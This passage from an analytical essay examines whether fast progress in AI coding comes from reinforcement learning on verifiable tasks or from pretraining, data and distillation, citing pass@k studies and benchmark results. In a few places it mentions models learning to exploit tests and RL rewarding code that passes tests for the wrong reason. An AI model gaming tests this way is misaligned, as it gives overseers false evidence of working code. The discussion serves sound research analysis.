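Karpathy illustrates the fifth premise with a model that can restructure a 100,000-line codebase but advises a person to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, leaving the car at home.

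The fourth premise is stated more confidently than its evidence justifies. Karpathy was running an education company in 2025 and described the leading labs from outside. Kourabi and Patel make the more specific claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL computation. But they estimate that OpenAI mid-trains its models on five to ten trillion tokens, so a shared base model doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger-scale pretraining.

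Wei's evidence has a different weakness. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and the high rate of solved benchmarks can't show that AI solved them because they were easy to verify.

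### Pretraining, data and teachers as the main cause

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open models, set out the elicitation view in early 2025 in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares a model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next, but the chassis and engine make those gains possible. Lambert likewise accepts that most of the improvements users notice come after pretraining, but he argues that this later work extracts and amplifies useful behaviors the base model already has.

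Lambert's main evidence is that reinforcement learning needs so little material. One project trained models on up to 14.3 million worked examples in mathematics, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems produced far better results. That seems too few to teach a subject from scratch, but it could be enough to make a model use what it had already learned.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the case for data. Millidge, a researcher who has worked on training language models, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, though the two have nearly identical designs. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger training set, which is also closer to the tasks used to evaluate models. He also gives data part of the credit for the success of reinforcement learning (RL), which he says began to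 work when models became good enough to earn some reward without it. This is consistent with GRPO, where a task the model never solves produces no update.

Programming offers unusually rich material of this kind. *Why AI agents are so good at coding* roughly estimates that models can learn from about 100 billion lines of open-source code, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow has some 20 million questions with explanations. Distillation can add worked solutions from stronger models. The same public repositories supply tests for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub into 21,336 tasks with working tests. Abundant public code therefore helps both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which makes their effects hard to separate.

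Labs also have financial reasons to focus on coding. Miessler (2026), in *Coding is a Meta-Task*, thinks labs concentrate on it mainly because customers will pay for it. Fast Company Middle East adds that coding tools can help the labs develop new models faster. Kourabi and Patel found that coding environments were the type in highest demand, and they believe buyers have acquired failed startups for their private code.

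By 2026, Karpathy had revised his explanation to account for this. In the Sequoia interview, he gave it as "verifiable" plus "labs care", and in a later post Karpathy (2026) wrote that expected revenue determines what labs include in RL training. Many tasks are easy to check but not profitable enough for labs to include. He also recalled reading that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pretraining. In this account, the gain came from examples, even though a computer can check a chess game perfectly.

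The elicitation argument can be stated like this:

1. Reinforcement learning can reward only attempts that the model already makes at least occasionally.
2. Which attempts it makes depends on what it learned from pretraining, mid-training, chosen examples and the outputs of stronger models.
3. Code has vast public training data and heavy commercial investment, and the quality of the data has improved greatly.
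4. RL produces large gains from too few problems to have taught the underlying knowledge.

Conclusion: RL mostly draws out what earlier training supplied, so the main cause of fast progress in coding lies in that training.

The first premise is true of a single update but less decisive over a long run. After learning to solve easier tasks, a model may make attempts that its starting version would almost never have made, and later updates can reinforce those. Lambert wrote before labs had published much about very long RL runs. He also conceded that post-training can teach new skills, that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and that teaching might eventually matter more than elicitation.

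Millidge gives no detailed measurements and calls his essay "theoretically just vibes", although it draws on experience in the field. He also counts custom RL environments as data, so if a lab built a thousand new coding tasks with tests, he would call it "data progress", while Karpathy would credit the same work to RLVR. The dispute is therefore partly about labels. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* avoids this problem by studying only pretraining. It reports a small experiment in which better data contributed more than better model design, but it still credits RL with many of the gains of the last two years.

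### Is checking really easier than producing?

Lambert and Millidge accept that tests work as a training signal. A different objection to verifier's law is that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. The standard example in computer science is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

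The same problem arises in ordinary software. A careful programmer can write a secure program by using only simple, well-understood methods, but a reviewer of someone else's program has to rule out flaws anywhere in it, including any the author may have hidden on purpose. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, doesn't remove the difficulty, because writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program.

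There are two good replies. First, a reviewer can reject any program that is too obscure to check and ask for a clearer one, so uncheckable programs matter less than they first appear to. Second, confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike writes that people miss many bugs in a large codebase, but can fairly easily judge a single possible bug that a second model points out.

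One input that makes a program fail proves that it has a bug, but to show that it has none, a reviewer still has to account for every possible input. Repairing each reported bug doesn't do that. People may also underestimate how often checking fails, because they never notice the flaws they missed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need checking to be easier in general, because a trainer can leave out tasks that lack a usable check. The check also has to be right only often enough for its rewards to steer training towards better programs. Wei notes that reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but that preparing good test cases in advance makes each later check quick. In the Django example, adding one test let the existing suite grade any number of attempted repairs.

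The objection therefore doesn't refute the checkability argument for tasks with good tests, but it limits the second premise. Passing tests shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. This limitation matters more in training than in ordinary programming, because RL reinforces any program that passes, including those that pass for the wrong reason. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly welcomes Karpathy's focus on verification but warns that verifying AI's work might prove harder than training the models.

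### Progress on the part that tests capture

The measurement view starts from this gap between passing tests and doing the whole job well. Karpathy is the clearest example of someone who holds it, although he also argued that RLVR drove most of 2025's progress. In his review of that year, he wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks. A benchmark needs an automatic check, which also makes it usable as an RL environment. Labs can train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying its questions, and this will raise the score more than it improves general ability.

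Millidge makes a similar point with an analogy. A child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child from the jungle, even if neither has seen the questions. The prepared child has real skills, but the exam result is weak evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. Millidge doesn't consider this fraud, since developers mostly aim at tasks that people want models to do.

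One of Karpathy's own projects shows what tests can miss. He used an agent to build MenuGen, an app that shows pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched purchases to users by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for the two services would pay and receive nothing. A test that used the same address for both would pass. To write a test that fails, someone must first realize that the addresses can differ, by which point they have already found the design mistake.

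In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), Willison reported that the bottleneck in software development had moved to testing and that software had become harder to evaluate. If models produce code faster than people can establish that it is good, the output of finished software won't rise as much as coding speed.

The argument has these steps:

1. Labs train models on the parts of software work that have automatic checks, and most benchmarks measure the same parts.
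2. Professional software work also includes deciding what to build, choosing a sound design, keeping the program secure and making it easy to change later. Tests capture these things poorly.
3. Labs can create training tasks that resemble a popular benchmark.
4. Improvement on the tested parts carries over only partly to the rest.

Conclusion: progress in software work as a whole has been slower than the scores suggest.

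The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which examples such as MenuGen can't establish. They show that agents still make design mistakes, but not whether agents make them as often as in 2024. Similarly, the low scores on FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark based on maintainers' standards, may be due to slow progress or simply a harder test.

Informal evidence also suggests broad improvement. Karpathy told Sequoia that he noticed a stark change in December 2025. He said agents' code came out fine even when he asked for larger pieces, and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it. This is one expert's impression from his own side projects, without a benchmark, but it counts against any strong version of the measurement view that confines progress to the tests.

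### Where the views disagree about facts

Several of these disagreements are open to measurement:

- **New or existing ability.** Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether training makes existing behaviors more likely or changes what the model can practically reach. If elicitation is the whole story, the starting model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts, which pass@k studies can test.
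- **The share of each training stage.** Holders of the checkability view expect most of the gain to disappear if a developer leaves out RL. Holders of the elicitation view expect better data and distillation to reproduce much of it.
- **Cost.** Karpathy's account requires execution rewards to buy more improvement for the same money than human or model judgment does.
- **The reliability of tests.** The more often wrong or unacceptable code passes, and the more often models learn to exploit the tests, the less the scores mean.
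- **Transfer.** On the measurement view, training on tested tasks should do much less for design, maintenance and work outside programming than for the tests themselves.
- **Future gains.** If checkability is the main cause, more and harder RL environments should keep producing progress. If RL only draws out what a model already has, gains should level off until pretraining, data or teacher models improve.

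## Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or sharpens old ability

The elicitation view holds that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly draws out abilities a model already has. If so, the original model should solve the same problems as the RL-trained one, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on mathematics, code and problems about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that RL makes correct solutions more frequent but doesn't produce fundamentally new ones. Most of the later debate starts from their paper. The evidence is much stronger for mathematics than for code.

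### Pass@k and what it measures

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, and a benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The usual score, pass@1, is near zero both for tasks the model can't solve and for tasks it solves rarely. A model with a 1% success rate on a task will almost certainly fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Researchers therefore use a large k, often between 128 and 1,024, to find out which tasks a model can solve at all. Pass@k at such a large k doesn't measure usefulness, since a user with 256 programs still has to find the correct one. The value of k also has to stay realistic because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens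 would eventually produce a correct solution.

Nobody knows p in advance, and making k attempts just once gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and k is 5. There are 252 possible groups of five, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

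A small example with two tasks shows how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k:

| | Success rate, task A | Success rate, task B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with a single attempt, but from 35 attempts onward, where the two models' pass@k curves cross, the starting model is more likely to solve a randomly chosen task at least once.

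A crossing means that the losses outweigh the gains at large k. The model may still have learned something from RL, because it could learn to solve one new task while losing the ability to solve two old ones.

### Results on code

Yue and colleagues compared two RL-trained code models with the models they started from. CodeR1-Zero-7B started from a Qwen model that could already follow instructions and was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. In this comparison, "old ability" therefore includes what the starting models learned after pretraining as well as during it.

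The main test was LiveCodeBench, with 279 problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. Yue and colleagues also tested CodeR1-Zero on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more thorough tests to two existing collections of short problems. Their curves for the code results follow the same pattern as in mathematics. The trained model leads at small k, but the starting model overtakes it as k grows.

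The paper gives exact counts for only one slice of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The starting model solved 23 of these at least once. CodeR1-Zero solved 20, missing four that the starting model had solved and gaining one that it had never solved. This is weak evidence by itself, because if gains and losses were equally likely, five problems would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time.

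Another concern is that a wrong program can pass weak tests by luck. Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for code because guesses can hardly ever pass every unit test, but that depends on the tests. If a problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and has seven tests, a program that answers at random passes all seven once in 128 attempts on average, so 256 such programs have an 87% chance of producing at least one pass. More realistically, a program may mishandle a rare case that the tests omit, and a large k gives the model hundreds of chances to write such a program. Since RL tends to make a model's answers less varied, weak tests could favor the starting model at large k. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the model's reasoning on some of the hardest mathematics and image problems, but they report no similar check for code.

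Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found no clear crossing on code. Yang tested two other RL models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, on the 542 problems of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Both improved on their starting model's pass@1, and neither fell reliably behind it at any k up to 64. But both fell behind at every k when Yang cut the maximum answer length, which many papers don't report, from about 8,000 tokens to 2,000. The shorter limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with 50% of the starting model's.

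Yang's code test doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' finding. It covers different models, easier problems and fewer attempts, and a small loss could go undetected with only 542 problems. In code, RL's advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows, as it did in Gehring and colleagues' experiments with error messages. It is much less certain that the starting model usually overtakes the RL-trained one.

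### Results on mathematics

There is more evidence from mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters outscored its RL-trained version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts per problem (k = 128). On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a smaller starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

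After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, one model's pass@1 on the training problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On separate test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' success. In one check, a starting model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly.

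Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model. Their evidence is that the starting model assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's answers. But they measured this on only two AIME problems, which is too few to support a general claim about where reasoning comes from.

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. In 2025, Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argued that prolonged RL across diverse domains expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yang's study includes a direct test of the ProRL model on mathematics.

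Yang first tested which crossings are larger than chance would produce. Neighboring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same attempts, so a chance difference can look like a steady trend. Yang's test therefore puts an error band around the whole curve and accepts a crossing only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with answer limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. All four had curves that visibly crossed, but only one passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after Yang corrected for the number of models tested. The losses may still be real, since a test of that size can easily miss them. For ProRL, for example, Yang estimates that it would detect the loss only about a fifth of the time.

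The limit on answer length also affects the comparison. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's, which hid the starting model's advantage at large k. The two models' curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed within the margin of error at 16,000, and crossed clearly at 32,000.

Yang therefore ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems that don't appear in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 attempts per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. In the table, a "lost" problem is one that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. A "gained" problem is the reverse, and those counts follow from Yang's totals.

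| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Some problems switch columns by chance, because a model that solves a problem about once in 128 attempts will often miss it altogether. But the net losses of the two smaller models are too large to be due to chance. For ProRL, this is evidence against the claim that longer training expands what a model can solve, at least in competition mathematics with up to 128 attempts. The claim remains open for other domains. The two larger models show no reliable loss, so the pattern doesn't hold for RL in general.

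The lost problems closely resemble task B in the example above. The starting model solved two of the AIME problems at the same rate, in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. RL helped or did little harm on most of the hard problems, and about 3% of them accounted for the whole loss. On those problems, the trained models usually finished their answers properly but kept reaching the same wrong answer. Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to some of them. Even after 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

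To see whether other training has the same effect, Yang trained four versions of a small model with RL, using GRPO, and another with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,405 worked solutions. Each was tested on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. With one attempt, RL improved the score by about 23 points and SFT by about 12. But all four RL versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096, although only one of these crossings was statistically certain. The SFT version stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and led it by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. These were short runs of 100 to 132 updates, so they don't settle what much longer training would do.

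Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k they tested. Both results support the elicitation view's claim that teachers and chosen examples widen what a model can do.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a teacher with RL. In ordinary RL, the very problems that would extend a model's range give almost no signal, because every attempt at them usually fails. Their method has three stages, which they repeat three times:

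1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those that the model solves rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit.
3. Run GRPO on a selection that includes hard problems but leaves enough solvable ones to supply rewards.

The new method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The new method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, but it failed in 38 cases that a starting model had solved.

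This is good evidence that training can extend a model's range with very little outside help, but not that RL can do so alone. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate their effect from that of RL. Some starting scores also look suspiciously low. One model distilled for long reasoning solved only 15% of a standard set of problems on the first attempt, far below what such models normally achieve. If tight limits on answer length or formatting errors held it back, part of its later improvement may have come from fixing those problems.

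### Agents and long tasks

Contest problems may be a poor guide to the multi-step work of coding agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied multi-step work with a search tool. Some of its questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. More attempts can't replace the second search, because the agent doesn't know what to search for until it has the first result.

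Zhai and colleagues gave each agent 64 attempts at 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching. The starting model solved 77 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. SFT on the same 200 training problems reduced the number to 73, the opposite of its effect in Yang's experiment. They conclude that RL teaches agents new capabilities on tasks of this kind, but a gain of five and a loss of one could easily be chance.

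Repository repair also requires steps that build on one another. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the starting model, then trained it with RL on the rest. The model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench rose from about 32% to 42%. A single score can't show whether the model learned to solve new tasks or became more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The filtering is consistent with the elicitation view's premise that RL only works if the model already succeeds occasionally.

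In long tasks, though, greater reliability may matter more than new skills. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it completes about 61%. RL could produce that hundredfold improvement without teaching the agent any new kind of step. The improvement would look much smaller on pass@256, because the less reliable agent already has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

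If the same two agents attempt a task with 500 steps, the first succeeds about once in 140 billion attempts and the second succeeds 8% of the time. No practical pass@k test would find any success by the first agent, so the second agent's success would look like a new ability. A gain can therefore count as new or old ability depending on whether researchers measure whole tasks or single steps. Real agents can use a failed test to correct a mistake, so one bad step doesn't always make the task fail, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

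The elicitation view may be correct about where a model's individual skills come from but still understate how much RL has contributed to progress in coding. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench normally count one attempt, and so do most users. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RL algorithms on mathematics, every trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. RL could deliver large further gains there just by making rare successes common.

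## How the gains divide among pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning

How much reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model depends on the training that came before it. A developer can measure how much worse a model does without one stage of training. Dividing the total improvement among all of them is harder, because each one's share can depend on the order in which the stages are counted.

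### Why the shares don't add up

A hypothetical model scores 20 on a coding benchmark. Mid-training alone would raise the score to 30, RL alone to 40, and both together to 45.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | 20 | 40 |
| With mid-training | 30 | 45 |

Mid-training and RL together add 25 points. If RL is counted first, it accounts for 20 of them (80%) and mid-training for 5. If mid-training is counted first, it accounts for 10 and RL for 15 (60%). Both counts are correct, and they differ because RL fixes some of the failures that mid-training would also have fixed.

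Averaging the two orders, known in game theory as the Shapley value, attributes 17.5 points, or 70%, to RL. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't predict how much the developer would lose by skipping a stage. Skipping RL would lose 15 points and skipping mid-training would lose 5, which add up to only 20 of the 25-point gain.

Stages can also depend on each other. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B with and without SFT and RL, then tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

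| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| With SFT | 23.7% | 35.7% |

RL lowered the original model's score by about 4 points, but raised the score by 12 points when applied after SFT. Its share of the total gain is therefore −14% if it is counted first and +39% if it is counted after SFT. RL probably failed on the original model because that model hardly ever solved these tasks, which left almost no successes to reinforce. On an easier set of terminal tasks, RL alone raised the score from 1.3% to 7.8%.

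Some gains are roughly additive. For the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But data and model design are both parts of pretraining, so the result is only weak evidence of how gains from pretraining and RL combine.

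Reusing successful rollouts as mid-training data also hides part of RL's contribution. If a lab compares versions of a new model trained with and without an RL stage, everything the model learned from those rollouts will count as a gain from mid-training, even though RL helped an earlier model produce them.

Developers can also use tests to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, so execution feedback can account for a larger share of progress than reinforcement learning does.

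### Learning from a teacher or from trial and error

DeepSeek published the best-known early comparison in its January 2025 report on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale RL and taught another copy to imitate R1's solutions. The distilled copy did clearly better in both mathematics and code, which showed that distillation was the better choice for a small model when a strong teacher was available. But R1, a much larger model, had itself learned through RL, so the distilled copy's gains also depended partly on RL.

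A newer paper, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), separates the stages in more detail. The researchers trained NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano for programming contests and tested it on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The problems are worth 600 points in total, with partial credit for solving easier versions.

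| Stage | Points at IOI 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt per problem | 130 | |
| After SFT on a teacher's solutions | 280 | +150 |
| After RL | 291 | +11 |
| With repeated attempts and feedback | 468 | +177 |

The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generated 1.2 million solutions with reasoning, and the student trained on them for three epochs. The reinforcement learning stage that followed used an all-or-nothing reward.

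This time it makes little difference whether RL is counted before or after SFT. Ficek and colleagues also applied RL directly to the starting model, and 30 steps raised its score from 130 to about 149. The same 30 steps after SFT added about 12 points. RL therefore accounts for between 7% and 12% of the gain from training.

But the RL stage was very short. Ficek and colleagues selected the version from step 39, after about 40,000 attempts, while Li and colleagues' run on simple puzzles used almost 800,000. Each attempt in the RL stage received only one reward, though it could be up to 255,000 tokens long. The experiment shows that a short RL run can't replace a large set of good examples, but it didn't test a long one.

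The starting model, Nemotron-3-Nano, had already been post-trained. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another model that NVIDIA made from the same pretrained base, using a different combination of RL and distillation. In Ficek and colleagues' tests, that model earned 37.2% of the olympiad points with one attempt per problem, compared with 21.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Much of what a model can do therefore depends on post-training as a whole, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of distillation.

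The largest gain in the table came without changing the model's weights. Ficek and colleagues' method, GenCorrect, generates up to 200 programs for a problem, groups similar ones and submits ten different programs to the contest's grader. The grader returns a score for each part of the problem. The model then uses earlier programs and their scores to write new ones. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that contestants may make per problem.

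The first round, which had no feedback, raised the average score from 291 to 361. The next four rounds added about 107 points and took the model past the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Those rounds included both feedback and 40 more submissions, so the extra attempts alone would probably have produced some of that gain. Taking the best result on each part from 200 independent programs gave 461 points without any feedback, but the rules allow only a quarter as many submissions.

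Even counting its best results from 200 programs, the starting model scored only 272 points, fewer than the trained model scored with one. Training therefore did more than increase the frequency of solutions the starting model could already find within 200 attempts. SFT supplied most of the gain, which is consistent with the pass@k evidence that learning from a teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

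Ficek and colleagues also fine-tuned the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra without adding any RL for contests. Its share of the olympiad points rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, more than the smaller model scored. But they started from a version that had already been trained with RLVR, so "SFT alone" describes only the last stage of its training. They later adapted this model for the 2026 olympiad and ran it unofficially on the new problems under the contestants' time limits. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

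Imitation also did well on repository tasks. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 transcripts of GLM-4.7 at work, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%. Two other projects had trained the same starting model with RL alone, and their models scored 39.4% and 42.2% in the same tests. Those projects used about 4,500 tasks each, with different software and training budgets, so the gap isn't a fair measure of imitation against RL. Still, the 54.0% score shows that developers can get a model to solve more than half of the benchmark without an RL stage of their own.

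A student's score after distillation depends on both the teacher's ability and how well the student can learn from the teacher's way of working. Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues tried, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student. That student solved 21.7% of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, while one trained on Kimi K2.5's transcripts solved 33.3%.

On the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, RL made up for a shortage of SFT examples. SFT on 10,000 transcripts followed by RL on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9% across seven agent benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for SFT alone on 100,000 transcripts. The larger SFT run still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 38.9% against 31.9%.

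The RL tasks that worked best were short programming puzzles. After training on them, the agent spent less time in loops of thinking and searching and moved more directly from exploring the code to editing and submitting. The puzzles had no repository to search, so RL probably improved the agent's use of skills it had already learned from SFT.

### What mid-training adds

Mid-training can give a model some of the same skills before SFT or RL begins. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) tested this on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its 68.6 billion tokens of mid-training data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. Each example presented the issue, the relevant files and the successive edits in the order an agent would encounter them. The experiment then used two different sets of examples for SFT.

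| SWE-bench Verified | No mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker SFT data | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| Stronger SFT data | 56.6% | 58.2% |

Mid-training added 8.4 points with the weaker examples but only 1.6 with the stronger ones. This is the same overlap as in the imaginary example, measured on a real model. Mid-training accounts for 42% of the full rise from 38.0% to 58.2% if counted first, and 8% if counted last.

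Although the recipe had no RL stage, the stronger examples the model learned to imitate also relied heavily on execution feedback. GLM-4.6 produced them as agent transcripts in sandboxes, and the researchers kept only those whose final code passed the tests. Adding both passing and failing transcripts to the mid-training data raised the final score slightly further, to 58.5%.

Kimi-Dev, an earlier open model built on the same Qwen model, had already been through its own mid-training and RL. After SFT on the stronger examples, it scored 56.2%, about the same as the Qwen model that had received only SFT. Little of the benefit of Kimi-Dev's RL remained, possibly because that RL had used a fixed sequence of steps rather than an agent that chose its own.

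In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at NVIDIA. They gave the company's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model up to 500 billion tokens of mid-training, then applied the same supervised fine-tuning to versions with and without it. The full 500 billion tokens raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5%, on a multilingual version from 55.8% to 62.8%, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 32.0% to 35.5%.

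Most of the mid-training data came from human software work, such as whole repositories, pull requests and logs from building and testing code. Transcripts of AI agents made up only 10%, but they accounted for most of the gain in an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens. After SFT, the model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training that excluded the transcripts, and 63.5% with mid-training that included them. Other models had written the transcripts, so much of the gain from mid-training was a gain from distillation.

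The size of the gain also depends on the agent program the model works in. In the same experiment, mid-training added 3.8 points in OpenHands and 19.0 in Codex, with an average of 11.6 across six programs. Testing only in OpenHands would have shown about a third of the average gain.

Much smaller additions of training data can also help. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) hid functions in ordinary Python files and trained models to fill them in. Three small models trained on 2.6 billion tokens of this data gained about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, with their later agent training unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning and code for the missing functions, so this method also involved a teacher model.

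Earlier training can interfere with RL as well as prepare for it. Singhal and colleagues observed, as other researchers had, that a model gains less from RL after a very long SFT stage. A mid-training mixture made mostly of agent transcripts would amount to another long SFT stage, with too much imitation, so they limited the transcripts to between 10% and 15% of the mixture.

They ran one short RL test. The mid-trained model started about 2 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and was still ahead after 20 steps, at 63.0% to 60.4%. Neither model had improved, so the test shows only that RL didn't immediately erase the advantage. Each of their training comparisons is a single run, and they didn't test whether the same number of tokens would have helped more in pretraining or SFT.

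### More reinforcement learning on models that already had it

Cognition works at the opposite end of the training process, starting from models that have already been through extensive RL. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company continued training Kimi K2.7 on coding tasks. Cognition later did the same with Kimi K3 to make SWE-2.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
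|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | not reported | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | not reported | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Further RL added 12.2 points on FrontierCode in the first case and 5.8 in the second. These are large gains for models that had already had so much RL, and Pan and colleagues conclude that RL can improve models much further than people had believed. Part of the gain may come from specialization, since Cognition could train for the coding tasks and software it cares about, while a general-purpose model has to serve many kinds of users.

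Cognition created FrontierCode and uses the same principles of good software engineering to guide its training, so the benchmark could favor its own models. Gains on other organizations' tests are better evidence, and SWE-2 improved on Kimi K3 by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of the three in the table. But Cognition reported these scores itself and sells the resulting models.

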